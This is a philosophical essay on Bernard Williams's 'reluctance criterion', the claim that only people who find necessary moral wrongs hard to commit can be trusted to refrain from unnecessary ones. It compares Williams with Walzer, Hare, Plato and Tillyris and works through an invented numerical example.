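# The reluctance criterion: should people who find moral wrongs hard to commit be trusted with dangerous power?

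## What is the reluctance criterion?

The reluctance criterion is a claim in moral and political philosophy about whom to trust with power. The claim is that only people who find it hard to commit a wrong when something really requires it are likely to refrain from it when nothing does. Bernard Williams (1929–2003), an English moral philosopher, made the claim in *Politics and Moral Character* (1978) but did not name it. He had politicians in mind, though he remarks that much of business involves the same pressures.

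Williams distrusted systematic moral theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains, and he was especially hostile to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever one produces the most happiness. This distrust shows in his starting question, which is what sorts of person we want and need as politicians rather than which acts a politician may permissibly do. He worries about politicians who reach the right answer too easily when it is a nasty one.

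Williams uses lawyers to examine why the public should care what such people are like, provided they get the answer right. He considers an argument that enforcing some legal rights takes lawyers who will do disagreeable things, such as harassing a witness, and that any lawyer who is really effective at this must be fairly horrible. Since it is bad if people cannot enforce their rights, it is good that some lawyers are fairly horrible. Williams does not endorse this argument, but he thinks the public could live with its conclusion, because a lawyer's work has fairly narrow bounds and the client, at least, has no reason to regret the horribleness. A politician's work has much wider bounds. Also, a lawyer conceals things mainly from the other side, while a politician who conceals something for political reasons always conceals it from the electorate, the people he is working for.

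### Dirty hands and three kinds of case

Williams is interested in what philosophers call "dirty hands", where someone does wrong in order to do what their role or the greater good requires. His main subject is more banal than the bloodshed the phrase suggests. His list of morally disagreeable acts includes lying and misleading, breaking promises, allying temporarily with distasteful people, sacrificing the interests of worthy people to those of unworthy ones and, for those senior enough, coercion up to blackmail. He counts trying to stay in office as part of a politician's business, but not getting rich, so he leaves out pocketing public money.

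Suppose a housing minister needs six votes from a small party to pass a bill that will rehouse several thousand families. In return, the party wants a junior post for one of its members, a mediocre man. The minister has already promised that post to the colleague who spent two years drafting the bill. She needs his work until the vote, so when he asks about the job, she tells him she hasn't decided. The bill passes, and the colleague learns of the appointment from a newspaper. The minister had good reasons for what she did, but she broke her promise to him and misled him about it.

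Williams sets aside two other kinds of case that resemble this one. The first is a clear exception, such as breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to save a drowning child. You still owe your friend an explanation, but once you have given it, your friend has no complaint left, and it would be unreasonable for you to keep feeling uneasy. In the second, the exception is less obvious, so unease makes sense, but it is unease about whether you chose correctly and should go away once that doubt is settled.

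The other is the tragic choice, in which one might say that whatever the agent does is wrong. Williams treats such cases as real but rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* similarly distinguishes moral dilemmas in the strict philosophical sense, where the moral objections to both options are equally strong, from cases of dirty hands, where one option is necessary.

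The minister's case is neither of these, because she may have no doubt about what to do and her situation is ordinary. Williams says that such choices are clear because they are part of the business of politics, though he hopes not too often. He says that a politician who refuses on principle ever to make them probably cannot seriously pursue even the moral aims of politics. The case is distinctive because the colleague can still justly complain that the minister wronged him, even if she explains everything and he understands it all and agrees that the bill mattered more. Williams would worry about a politician who sincerely thought this complaint rested on a misunderstanding.

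Williams partly accepts the reply that people in politics know what they have signed up for, which he calls Truman's kitchen-heat principle. He agrees that anyone in politics who expects no rough treatment has misunderstood the trade. But some victims are outside politics, and some people in politics are treated worse than they could reasonably have expected.

The *moral cost*, or moral remainder, is the wrong done to the victim that remains even when an act is justified, as distinct from any loss of welfare. Williams thinks it is largest when the justification appeals to good consequences and the act sacrifices somebody's right, because part of the point of a right is that good consequences cannot simply override it. He adds that people who reason from consequences weigh an outcome by its value multiplied by its probability. In politics the values are enormous, or are easy to think enormous,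 so the product can look large even when the probability is tiny. An official who believes that a policy would save a million lives can give it one chance in ten thousand of working and still count an expected hundred lives saved, so the victim loses a right for a benefit that is very unlikely to occur.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on dirty hands objects that Williams's list includes too many acts. Most of them are normally wrong but sometimes permissible. For example, lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding wrongs nobody. The entry also considers a politician who passes over a better-qualified colleague to give a ministry to a coalition partner, and finds this disappointing but not immoral. The objection seems right about the list, but it does less damage to the three-way distinction, because Williams can test any type of act by whether the victim still has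 a just complaint after hearing the full explanation. The would-be murderer has no such complaint. The minister's colleague does, because she promised him the job and then misled him to keep him working. If she had only appointed someone else, he might have had none.

### What the criterion claims

Williams writes that unless people are "reluctant or disinclined to do the morally disagreeable" in cases that truly demand it, they do not have "much chance" of refraining in cases that don't. He calls this basic to his argument. By reluctance he means feeling real disquiet on reaching the answer, as well as hesitating before it.

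The sentence makes reluctance close to a necessary condition of restraint. Williams thinks politicians who lack it have little chance of restraint, which still allows for the occasional cold-blooded politician who happens to refrain when he should. Reluctance doesn't guarantee restraint, since a minister may hate betraying her colleagues and still do it every month. Williams would also not want a politician who refuses every disagreeable act in high office, because he holds that politics cannot exist as an activity unless some moral considerations are set aside. He wants someone who does such acts only when they are necessary, and who minds doing them.

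In his *Spectator* review of the collection containing the essay, Anthony Quinton put the idea more mildly, saying that a politician who is not reluctant about necessary evils will be less restrained about unnecessary ones. This is a claim about degree, and it is easier to believe than Williams's. If only Quinton's version is true, a lack of reluctance counts against a candidate but comes nowhere near ruling the candidate out. Williams gives two reasons for his stronger version, one about how people deliberate and one about moral loss, but no evidence about how actual politicians behave.

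Even if reluctance restrains people, it does not follow that only reluctant people should be trusted with power. Someone could accept the criterion and still give power to an unreluctant person, if courts, colleagues or voters could be relied on to stop the unnecessary wrongs. Williams thinks institutions matter, and he sketches some ways a political system might attract or repel people with the right dispositions. But he does not suggest that a good system would make those dispositions unimportant.

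By reluctance, Williams means a settled disposition, which is valuable because of how it affects the next decision. He sees no merit in politicians who are as ruthless as the rest but unhappy about it. "Sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians," he says, least of all for successful ones. A person can have the disposition without showing much discomfort, and visible discomfort doesn't prove that someone has it.

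The criterion also answers a more radical doubt, which Williams raises in another essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He says that the question of dirty hands, in its strongest form, is whether the politician's own moral consciousness is irrelevant. The doubt is that if the job requires the act, it makes no difference how the office-holder sees it. On the reluctance criterion, it does make a difference, because the same person will face the next case, in which the job may not require such an act.

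At the end of *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams extends this idea from squalid acts to acts that would ordinarily be crimes, such as murder and torture. He rejects the common view that you may not order anything you would not be prepared to do yourself. Leaders who were prepared to do such things themselves, he warns, "might be far too willing to order" them. So if a state is ever justified in such an act, the fact that its leader could not have done it personally does not count against the leader, and may count in the leader's favour.

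### Walzer's guilty politician

The American political theorist Michael Walzer had given the problem its current name five years earlier, borrowing it from a play by Sartre. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagines a decent candidate in an election that ought to be won. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local fixer who controls votes and wants four years of school construction contracts in return. The candidate puts off his aides and refuses even to consider how the deal would affect the campaign. Walzer says his reluctance isn't very interesting if the thought of bargaining with this man merely makes him feel unclean, but it becomes interesting if he has reasons for it. Perhaps his supporters back him because they think he won't make such deals, or he suspects that his own ambition makes this one tempting, or he simply thinks it dishonest. Walzer hopes that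 he will make the deal anyway, and wants him to be the one who makes it precisely because he has scruples about it.

Williams does not distinguish scruples from squeamishness, but his criterion needs that distinction. A politician who is repelled by ward bosses but feels nothing about misleading the public is reluctant about the wrong thing.

In Walzer's second case, a new leader, elected to end a colonial war, orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where several bombs are hidden. The leader believes that torture is always wrong, but he gives the order to save the people in the buildings where the bombs are. Walzer thinks the leader is now guilty, not merely sad, and that his willingness to acknowledge and bear that guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it. "It is by his dirty hands that we know him," Walzer writes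 of the moral politician. He thinks someone who was only a politician would pretend that his hands were clean.

Walzer and Williams agree that a justified act can leave a wrong behind it, and that a good politician will know this. Walzer treats guilt over a past act as evidence about the person who did it, while Williams is interested in what the person will do next. Walzer's version therefore depends much more on what other people can see, and he knows that this is a weakness. He describes the "suffering servant", who lies and sends others to their deaths with a heavy heart and tells everyone that they cannot know how much he suffers. They can't, because he alone decides his punishment. Walzer suspects such people of masochism or hypocrisy, though he concedes that the suspicion is often mistaken. He would like there to be a public penalty or penance that fits the crime, but he admits that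 nobody has the authority to impose it.

According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Walzer later became much stricter, holding that only something like a "supreme emergency", a threat to the survival of a whole community, could justify dirty hands. That may be the better view of when to torture or bomb cities, but it would leave few cases for the reluctance criterion to apply to, since most office-holders would never face a situation where wrongdoing was necessary. Williams's criterion relies on the minor betrayals of ordinary politics, which come up often enough for a person to form habits about them.

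### Reluctance to rule

Plato has a much older idea that sounds like Williams's. In the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates says that good men will not take office for money or honour, but only for fear of a penalty, the worst part of which is being ruled by someone worse than themselves. In the seventh book Plato goes further and says that the state whose rulers are most reluctant to govern is the best governed, and the state whose rulers are most eager is the worst. Part of his reason is that when office is a prize, people fight over it, and the fighting ruins both them and the city. He therefore wants rulers who do not love ruling and who have a better life to go back to, which in his view means philosophers.

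Plato's test concerns how people feel about having power, while Williams's criterion concerns how they feel about particular things they might do with it, and a person can easily meet one and not the other. Someone can accept high office as a tiresome duty and then lie to the public without discomfort, perhaps more easily because they feel their sacrifice has earned them some latitude. Someone who has wanted the job since childhood fails Plato's test, but may lose sleep over a broken promise and so meet Williams's. Williams regards the wish to stay in power as a proper part of a politician's profession, even though nobody can say exactly where it turns into plain ambition.

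## Why would finding a necessary wrong hard protect against unnecessary ones?

Williams supports the criterion with two arguments, which together take up about a page of *Politics and Moral Character*. One is about habit: people decide better about disagreeable acts if they are used to finding them hard. The other is about moral cost: a necessary wrong still wrongs somebody, so it is right to be troubled by it. He states both briefly and leaves some steps out. With those steps filled in, the reasoning goes like this:

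1. People in power meet many proposals for morally disagreeable acts. Some of these acts are necessary and most are not, but they often look alike to the person deciding.
2. Nobody has a disposition that consists simply in getting such decisions right every time.
3. How well people decide therefore depends partly on their habits of feeling and, in a group, on which hesitations the members can voice.
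4. A habit of reluctance makes people less likely to accept an unnecessary wrong.
5. The habit responds to a kind of act, such as lying or betraying, so anyone who has it will also feel it when the act is necessary.
6. Someone who feels no reluctance about a necessary wrong therefore probably lacks the habit, and has little protection against unnecessary wrongs.
7. A necessary wrong still wrongs its victim, so disquiet about it is correct, as well as being part of a useful habit.

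Williams argues for most of this, but he assumes that necessary and unnecessary wrongs look alike and that people with the habit feel reluctant about either kind. The criterion depends on both assumptions. If necessary wrongs were easy to spot, nobody would need the habit to help them avoid unnecessary ones. And if people with the habit could feel reluctant only about unnecessary wrongs, a politician's calm about a necessary lie would give us no evidence about the next one.

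### How the habit works

Williams's account of why politicians do disagreeable things partly supports the idea that the cases look alike. Sometimes an important project would plainly fail without the act. But he also describes more insidious cases, in which the act seems necessary just to keep going, to head off opposition, or to stop a project from becoming impossible later. Reasons like these are nearly always available. Suppose the housing minister, a year after her bill has passed, wants to mislead another colleague, this time to avoid an awkward argument in cabinet. She can tell herself that a quarrel would weaken the government, and that the government builds houses. Williams calls this retreat to the overall worth of one's aims "Olympian". It is so removed from the particular case that moral qualms can't affect it, and the minister could use it to excuse any lie.

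Resolving to mislead people only when necessary would not help her, because she would still have to judge when it is necessary. She has to weigh a colleague's grievance, which is immediate and fairly small, against the government's survival, which is a large but distant concern. Williams thinks such weighing always involves "patterns of sentiment and reaction", in politics as in anything else. If misleading a colleague bothers her, she is likely to ask whether the quarrel would really do so much damage, which she may never ask otherwise. This is why he calls a habit of reluctance "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable".

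Politicians seldom decide alone, and what a group decides depends on which objections its members expect one another to take seriously. Williams recalls a politician who used to say "that is not a serious political argument" more or less whenever somebody raised a moral consideration, though he thinks this was partly bluff. In a cabinet full of such people, a minister who felt uneasy about a lie would have no effective way to say so. Shared feeling can also rule out wrongs. Williams says that in a fairly settled political system nobody even suggests having opponents killed, because people would think it outrageous or insane to mention it. He doesn't conclude that politicians must therefore be open to outsiders, since a clique may be holding out against people more ruthless than its members. But one reluctant person seems to give limited protection if everyone else in the room is untroubled.

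The habit shows itself even when the act really is necessary. The best illustration comes from one of Williams's opponents, R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher with views close to utilitarianism. Hare taught Williams at Oxford, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williams was always repelled by his approach to moral philosophy. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his baggage, because the police there will put pressure on her to find out what her father, who has already escaped, has been doing. The border guards ask what is in the trunk, and he lies. He is quite sure that he ought to lie, and even thinks he is being heroic, but he feels guilty as well as frightened. Lie detectors work, he says, because this happens to anyone with a minimally good upbringing. He is glad that it happens to him and thinks he would be a morally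 worse man if it didn't. His upbringing taught him to react to lying, and he can't turn that reaction off when a lie is justified.

A concession Williams makes in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* weakens this step. He doubts that most valuable dispositions could give way whenever a calculation of consequences required it. But he accepts that experience can, up to a point, shape some moral feelings to fit such calculations, and his examples are feelings about keeping promises and telling the truth. Broken promises and lies are also on his list of what politicians do. So an experienced minister might come to feel nothing about necessary lies and still hate unnecessary ones, and the criterion would wrongly count against her. But a minister who had stopped minding lies altogether would look exactly the same when a lie was necessary. Only her behaviour when a lie was unnecessary would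 show the difference, and by then she would already have the power.

### What reluctance is worth: an invented example

An example with invented numbers shows when the habit is worth having. Suppose a politician considers 100 proposals for disagreeable acts, of which 10 are necessary and 90 are not. She misjudges 10% of each kind, so she rejects 1 necessary act and accepts 9 unnecessary ones. If she is untroubled by such acts, she follows her judgment and does 9 necessary acts and 9 unnecessary ones. Half of the wrongs she commits are unnecessary, even though she judges 90% of the proposals correctly, because far more of the proposals are unnecessary than necessary.

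If she is reluctant, she reconsiders the 18 acts she was about to do. She drops 6 of the unnecessary acts and, by mistake, 1 of the necessary ones, leaving 8 necessary acts and 3 unnecessary ones. If *m* is how bad it is to miss a necessary act and *u* is how bad it is to commit an unnecessary wrong, her reluctance does more good than harm when *m* is less than 6*u*.

With perfect judgment, she would do all 10 necessary acts and nothing else. Reluctance could then only do harm, because a second look would find no mistakes and might deter her from a necessary act. Hare imagines such a being, the archangel, who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, and can take in every consequence of every option at once. Hare says the archangel would not need good dispositions at all.

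The break-even figure of six depends heavily on the assumptions. In every row of the table except the last, the second look still catches two-thirds of the unnecessary acts and loses one-ninth of the necessary ones.

| Assumption | Necessary acts dropped | Unnecessary acts dropped | Reluctance pays if a missed necessary act is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 6 | 6 times as bad as an unnecessary wrong |
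| Half of the proposals are necessary | 5 | 3.3 | 0.67 times as bad |
| Judgment errs 1% of the time | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.55 times as bad |
| The second look drops a third of everything | 3 | 3 | equally bad |

Reluctance is therefore most useful in someone who gets many tempting proposals, few of them necessary, and whose judgment is fairly good but not excellent. It might be a poor trait in a wartime leader for whom half of the disagreeable options are necessary. The last row shows that a general tendency to do less doesn't help much, so the reluctant person has to notice things on a second look that she missed on the first.

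Even if missing a necessary act is usually far more than six times as bad as an unnecessary wrong, the calculation should count only the necessary acts that a reluctant minister would miss. Those will mostly be close calls, where less was at stake or the act was less likely to help. She would be unlikely to let the housing bill fail, since it rehoused several thousand families and the broken promise hurt one man. If her reluctance were strong enough to make her do so, it would be a bad trait on these numbers.

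The example assumes that the untroubled politician errs equally in both directions, which is too favorable to her. Hare thinks that people "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves, especially under stress. He says it is only too easy to persuade yourself that a lie which gets you out of trouble does you a great deal of good and does other people little harm. If she wrongly accepts 20% of the unnecessary acts instead of 10%, she commits 18 of them, and a second look that caught two-thirds would prevent 12.

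The numbers fit Quinton's milder version of the criterion better than they fit Williams's. The untroubled politician still refrains from 81 of the 90 unnecessary acts, so it would be odd to say that she hasn't much chance of refraining. Williams's wording fits better if he means the chance of never committing an unnecessary wrong. If the untroubled politician's errors are independent, her chance of refraining from all 90 acts is about 1 in 13,000. However, the reluctant politician's chance is also low, at about 1 in 20.

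The arithmetic also doesn't require a feeling of reluctance. A calm person who always checked such proposals twice might do just as well, provided she noticed which ones needed checking.

### Does the habit need the moral cost?

The reluctant politician in the example would get the same results even if the eight necessary acts wronged nobody and her unease about them were an error. So the argument from habit doesn't depend on the argument from moral cost, and Williams treats the habit argument as the main one. He thinks anyone with a reasonable view of deliberation must accept it, but he expects fewer people to accept that reluctance about a necessary act is correct.

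But people who think about their own reactions may need a reason to keep the habit. Imagine two ministers, Anna and Ruth, who have each told a necessary lie and feel bad about it. Anna thinks she wronged the person she lied to. Ruth thinks she wronged nobody and that her unease is left over from childhood. Unlike Anna, Ruth has good reason to try to get over her unease, since it is unpleasant and, she thinks, mistaken. If she succeeds, she may also lose her unease about the lies she shouldn't tell.

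Believing that a necessary act can still be wrong may also make the second look more useful. If Anna is uneasy because of what she is about to do to a colleague, she will think about him and ask what she promised, whether she could tell him the truth, and whether she could give the coalition partner some other job. The answers help to show whether the act is necessary. Ruth's unease doesn't direct her to any particular question.

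Williams also wants the disquiet to continue after the person has decided what to do, which is harder to justify from habit alone. Hesitation beforehand is enough to prevent an unnecessary act. Disquiet afterwards comes too late to affect that decision, so the argument from habit can justify it only as a way to maintain the habit for later decisions. If the act wronged someone, a simpler explanation is that the person is right to be troubled.

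### Hare's two levels

Hare tries to preserve the habit of reluctance while denying that a justified act leaves any moral wrong behind. His view, set out in a 1978 lecture and developed in *Moral Thinking* (Hare 1981), divides moral thinking into an intuitive level and a critical level.

At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned when young, such as not lying and keeping promises, and they have strong feelings about breaking them. The principles have to be simple because people must be able to learn them and use them in new situations that only roughly resemble old ones. Hare compares doing without them to driving a car while deciding afresh, at every moment, how to steer and brake.

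At the critical level, a person looks at all the details of a case and asks what she could accept for every exactly similar case, including those where she is in someone else's position. Hare argues that this leads to the same judgments as those of an act-utilitarian, who chooses whichever act does the most good overall. People use critical thinking when their principles conflict and to choose which principles are worth teaching.

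Hare says that choice should depend on the cases people are likely to meet. If wearing a seat belt reduces the risk of injury in, say, 95% of severe collisions and increases it in 5%, then anyone who wants to avoid injury should wear one. This holds even though a novelist could describe a driver who, without a belt, would have been thrown clear of a burning car. A utilitarian can defend reluctance in the same way, because it prevents more harm than it causes. He can still admit that it sometimes stops people from doing a necessary act, as it did once in the example of 100 proposals.

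Hare insists that these principles are more than rules of thumb, which engineers and navigators use to save time and can drop without compunction. A decent person feels bad about breaking a promise, even when breaking it is right. Hare takes an example from the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which the commander of a warship drops depth charges on an enemy submarine, knowing that they will kill the survivors in the water. If he lets the submarine go, it will sink more ships. The commander is in anguish, and Hare agrees that we would think worse of him if he weren't.

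So Hare and Williams would both want the commander to feel much the same disquiet, but they disagree about what it shows. For Hare, the commander's sense that he ought not to do it expresses a sound general principle, which critical thinking overrides in this case. Hare thinks the commander did what he ought to have done, all things considered, and that no further wrong remains for his anguish to reflect. He applies the same reasoning to Williams's well-known example of a man who can save nineteen innocent people by shooting another innocent person. Hare says that we naturally have qualms about this because we have rightly learned to condemn killing the innocent, and that a utilitarian can approve of that upbringing. He argues that the qualms don't show that shooting would be wrong, and points out that even Williams seems to contemplate that it might be right.

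Hare's theory also gives leaders a reason to be cautious about their own reasoning. He holds that everyone is a mixture of the archangel and his opposite, a person who cannot think critically at all, and that people have to know themselves well to tell how far they can trust their own critical thinking. He warns that those who overrate themselves may turn into fallen archangels.

### Williams's answer

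In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams says that utilitarianism cannot make sense of reluctance about a necessary wrong, because it recognises only the harms that go into the decision, such as lost welfare, and has no concept of a wrong that remains once the decision is made. This is too strong. Hare can explain why people have the habit of reluctance, why they feel it even when the act is necessary, and why everyone should be glad that they do. But he cannot say that their disquiet is correct, all things considered, about the act they have just done.

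Seven years later, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams gave a better version of the objection. A utilitarian looking from the outside sees honesty as a device for producing acts that increase welfare. An honest person doesn't see her own honesty that way, and the theory implies that she shouldn't, because the device works only if she values truthfulness for its own sake. Williams asks who is then supposed to believe the theory. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick reserved it for an enlightened few, who might have to keep it secret while everyone else followed ordinary morality. Williams calls this "Government House utilitarianism" because of its colonial connections.

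Hare has the same person take both points of view at different times, theory in a cool hour and practice the rest of the time. Williams replies that the person doing the theorising is the same person who has the dispositions. If she sees her loyalty as a mere instrument during the cool hour, she will need some kind of "willed forgetting" to stop that thought from unnerving her when her loyalty is under pressure. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994), which discusses their dispute, considers the defence that a person is never vividly aware of both points of view at once, and concludes that this would be "a sort of mystification" even if it could be made to work.

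Walzer had already made a more practical objection in reply to an earlier paper by Hare. A man who believes only that guilt is useful has no reason to believe he is guilty. The more fully he accepts the theory, the less of this guilt he is likely to feel, although Walzer allows that some people might still feel it as a kind of superstitious anxiety. Walzer also thinks that if such a man is innocent, other people ought to help him stop feeling guilty. He gives the example of a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that nobody knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If the execution is right, we should be glad when this comforts someone. But if one of the men believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part for some overriding reason, and is comforted by the blanks, his belief wasn't serious. On Hare's theory, a leader who has done a necessary wrong is like the men who are right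 to shoot, except that other people have an interest in her continuing to feel bad.

Hare could say that this drawback is worth accepting, as parents accept it whenever they teach a child to feel bad about lying. He could also say that people can keep a feeling even when they believe it is out of place. People on a high balcony can feel afraid while knowing that the railing will hold, and Hare himself expects to feel guilty about a lie that he is sure he ought to tell. But a smuggler tells that lie once, while a minister may face such choices for twenty years. If she accepts Hare's theory, she can tell herself each time that, all things considered, she has wronged nobody, whereas Williams's view gives her no reason to stop minding. She would probably come to mind less under Hare's theory, but this is a question of psychology, and neither philosopher offers evidence about it.

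A utilitarian has to say that the reluctant politician was wrong to drop the one necessary act, but also that it is good that she is the kind of person who would drop it. Williams doubts that calling the choice wrong has much force if nobody would want her brought up to choose differently. Hare has a reasonable answer. He distinguishes the right act, which an archangel would choose, from the rational act, which is roughly the one most likely to be right given what people can know. Doctors make the same distinction when they defend a sensible treatment that turned out badly. But the distinction applies to her only if she dropped the act because she doubted that it was needed. If she knew it was needed and still couldn't do it, she was not making a reasonable guess, and Hare has to defend her character rather than her choice.

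Williams's argument that moral costs exist is weaker. He says the idea is deeply entrenched in many people's moral consciousness, but Hare's theory would lead us to expect that even if there were no such costs. People brought up to feel guilty about every lie will believe that a necessary lie wrongs someone, whether or not it does. The victims had the same upbringing, so their complaints don't settle the matter either.

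People who only want to choose good leaders can leave this question open. A voter who accepts Hare's theory still has reason to prefer a reluctant minister, and the voter's beliefs won't weaken the minister's feelings. But the voter would be relying on the minister to believe that a necessary act can still be wrong, which the voter thinks is false. This is uncomfortably close to Sidgwick's arrangement, except that the uninformed people are now the ones in government.

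### Ordering a wrong and doing it

Williams reasons in the same way when he warns that leaders who would kill or torture in person might order it too readily. He is replying to an argument that honourable people can hardly ever hold high office. The argument is that a state is sometimes justified in violence that no private citizen could justify, and some official is then justified in ordering it. But nobody may order what they would not be prepared to do themselves, and being prepared to do such things amounts to a criminal tendency. A leader who gives these orders rightly must therefore have a criminal tendency.

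He thinks the claim about criminal tendencies is false of much official violence, such as legal executions or police use of force. But it may be true of some irregular acts that states carry out, often abroad, in what they take to be the national interest. For these cases his reply depends on rejecting the rule about orders. People also use that rule in private life, for example when they say that you should be a vegetarian unless you would be prepared to work in an abattoir.

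The rule is attractive because it seems to stop leaders from ordering others to do what they couldn't face doing themselves. The argument from habit explains why Williams worries more about the leader who could face it. A leader who is ready to torture a prisoner herself has little reluctance left to make her question whether to order it, and she can order it many times without leaving her desk. If torture is ever justified, her readiness to do it then would suggest that she might also order it when it isn't.

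A leader's inability to do the act personally is much weaker evidence that the leader is safe, and Williams does not say that such leaders are. A president might be unable to bear hurting a man in front of him but sign orders for it every week because he never has to watch, so his squeamishness would protect nobody. Reluctance to give the order does protect the prisoner. A president who felt it would put off signing, ask what the prisoner is supposed to know, and want to hear what else the interrogators had tried.

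## Could a calm leader be better than a troubled one?

A president could calmly refuse to sign an order for torture until she knew what the interrogators had already tried. Some philosophers think that calm leaders can be as good as troubled ones, or better. Whether they are right depends on what "troubled" means, because writers on dirty hands often fail to distinguish between recognizing the moral wrong, feeling uneasy about it, and suffering.

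The housing minister *sees* the moral wrong in misleading her colleague if she knows that he has a just complaint against her and would admit it. She feels *disquiet* if this knowledge bothers her, so that she hesitates beforehand and remains uneasy afterwards. She *suffers* if she is in anguish about misleading him, or thinks that it has ruined her as a person.

Feeling disquiet, seeing a moral cost and thinking about the person wronged can each occur without the others. Ruth feels bad about a necessary lie but thinks she wronged nobody. Another minister might see the cost but not be troubled by it. A third might agonise over the state of his own soul and hardly think about the person he betrayed.

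Williams requires a politician to feel disquiet about a moral cost as well as see it. He says that disquiet "embodies a sensibility to moral costs". But he does not require the politician to suffer, and his remark about sackcloth suggests that he would distrust one who made much of their suffering.

*50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) reviews other philosophers' attempts to say more exactly what someone with dirty hands should feel. Regret seems too weak, since a bystander could feel it. Remorse seems to imply that the act had no justification. Williams described "agent-regret", which a careful driver might feel after killing a child through no fault of his own, but the minister misled her colleague on purpose. De Wijze therefore proposes "tragic-remorse", which combines remorse for the wrong with recognition of the circumstances that made it necessary. He reserves it for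 cases where other people's evil has forced the choice, which would exclude the minister, since there is nothing evil about a small party wanting a job for one of its members. But he also says that people who feel it are moved to justify themselves to those affected and to repair the harm. Disquiet after the act therefore has a practical use besides keeping up the habit of reluctance, because a minister whose broken promise still bothers her is more likely to explain herself to her colleague and look for another post for him.

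### Hoederer's calm

The problem of dirty hands takes its name from a play by Sartre, in which the politician Hoederer seems to feel no disquiet. He leads an underground communist party and wants to compromise with its rivals. Hugo, a young idealist in the party, says that he never lies to his comrades. Hoederer answers that he will lie when he must, and that his hands are dirty up to the elbows.

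The political theorist Demetris Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, argues that Hoederer is a good politician. He says that most writers on the subject accept a "no pain, no gain" hypothesis, that good politicians must agonise over their dirty acts and repent of them. These writers imagine a decent person forced by politics to act against what she values most. The philosopher Michael Stocker called this kind of split between motives and reasons "moral schizophrenia" and thought it incompatible with a good life. Hoederer has no such split, because he knew what politics would demand when he chose it and he wants to meet those demands. Tillyris credits him with what the philosopher Stuart Hampshire called "guilty knowledge", an experienced person's expectation that he will usually be choosing the lesser evil, which he can have without feeling guilty.

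One reply is that anyone who sees a moral cost must be in conflict, and that inner conflict hurts. Tillyris thinks people believe conflict hurts because they treat it as a malfunction, like an illness. He traces the idea to Plato, who wanted a harmonious soul to match his harmonious city. Hampshire preferred the opposite view, which he found in Heraclitus, that conflict is a normal part of life and even a source of vitality. Tillyris also borrows Derek Edyvane's argument that the usual view is circular. People infer that conflict is a malfunction because they find it painful, and then feel justified in finding it painful because they believe it is a malfunction.

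This is a good argument against requiring politicians to suffer, but a much weaker one against requiring them to feel disquiet. Tillyris groups Williams's "disquiet" with anguish, guilt and remorse, and calls them all suffering. Yet he says he does not want to argue that good politicians should feel no conflict. If inner conflict is normal, the minister has no reason to try to cure her unease, and Williams would want her to keep it.

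In an earlier paper, *'Learning how not to be good'*, Tillyris (2015) treated Williams as an ally. He criticises Walzer and his followers for their melodramatic picture of an innocent person crushed by remorse after a single terrible choice. A real politician who made a deal with a ward boss would soon have to decide whether to honour it, and whether to make another before the next election. Tillyris exempts Williams from this criticism because Williams expects such choices to recur and thinks a serious politician must be ready for them.

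A real disagreement remains, because Hoederer seems to lack disquiet as well as suffering. He says he lies when he must, but we can't tell from this what he would do when he didn't have to. Tillyris thinks Hoederer's loyalty to the proper goods of politics, such as order, security and protection against cruelty, would keep him responsible. But the housing minister had this kind of loyalty when she misled a second colleague to avoid a quarrel in cabinet. If she feels nothing about such lies, she needs some other way to notice that this one was unnecessary.

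Tillyris is right that Hugo is more dangerous than Hoederer. Hugo says he isn't afraid of blood, but he can't bear for the party to contaminate itself by working with its enemies. Hoederer accuses him of loving only principles, not people. However, this shows only that Hugo is troubled about the wrong thing, since he cares about the purity of his party, while a politician with Williams's disposition cares about the people she is about to wrong.

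Tillyris also gives a real example, Winston Churchill, who he says knew the moral costs of his wartime decisions but neither anguished over them nor repented. He quotes a note Churchill wrote to Lord Beaverbrook, one of his ministers, saying that the only sure way to defeat Hitler was an "exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. In the quoted passage, Churchill explains why he thought the bombing was necessary but does not mention the people it would kill. In a footnote, Tillyris cites the scholar Alex Bellamy, who found no sign that Churchill had moral concerns about terror-bombing when the campaign began. If Bellamy is right, Churchill was calm because he saw no moral cost, at least at first, so he is a poor example of a leader who sees the cost and accepts it. Tillyris also quotes Churchill on the "inward excitement" of balancing terrible things. Such excitement may help a leader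 keep going in a war, but someone who enjoys these decisions has less reason to ask whether they are necessary.

Tillyris ends the paper by criticising what he calls a "culture of contrition". The historian Tony Judt had described a public that expects its leaders to have the right feelings and display them. Tillyris thinks this demand confuses the standards of private life with those of politics. He may be right about voters who want displays of emotion, but the minister could feel all the disquiet Williams wants without telling voters about it.

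### Does guilt make people worse, or make them leave?

Even if suffering is an appropriate response to having done wrong, it might be bad for the person who has to make the next decision. In *Dirty Virtue*, Wiinikka-Lydon (2023) finds an unstated theory of virtue in Walzer's essay, in which "dirty" virtues allow a politician to choose the lesser evil while recognising that it is still wrong. He thinks the theory is odd because it requires the politician to be guilty and to feel guilty, and so to suffer to some degree. He compares these virtues with the philosopher Lisa Tessman's "burdened virtues", which The Other Journal's *Bearing One Another's Burdens* (2023) defines as traits that suit people to fighting injustice but also undermine the people who have them. Wiinikka-Lydon concludes that guilt may damage practical reasoning and character more than Walzer allows.

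Some of his earlier work suggests how this could happen. He argued that people with dirty hands can suffer a "moral injury", in which, as Nick and de Wijze report, they feel they can no longer live up to what they expect of a good person. If the minister comes to think of herself as a liar, she may see less point in avoiding the next lie. Guilt could also distort how she judges the first lie. If it was unnecessary, she betrayed her colleague for nothing, which would make her guilt worse, so she has a motive to keep believing it was necessary. She may then judge the next lie by the same low standard.

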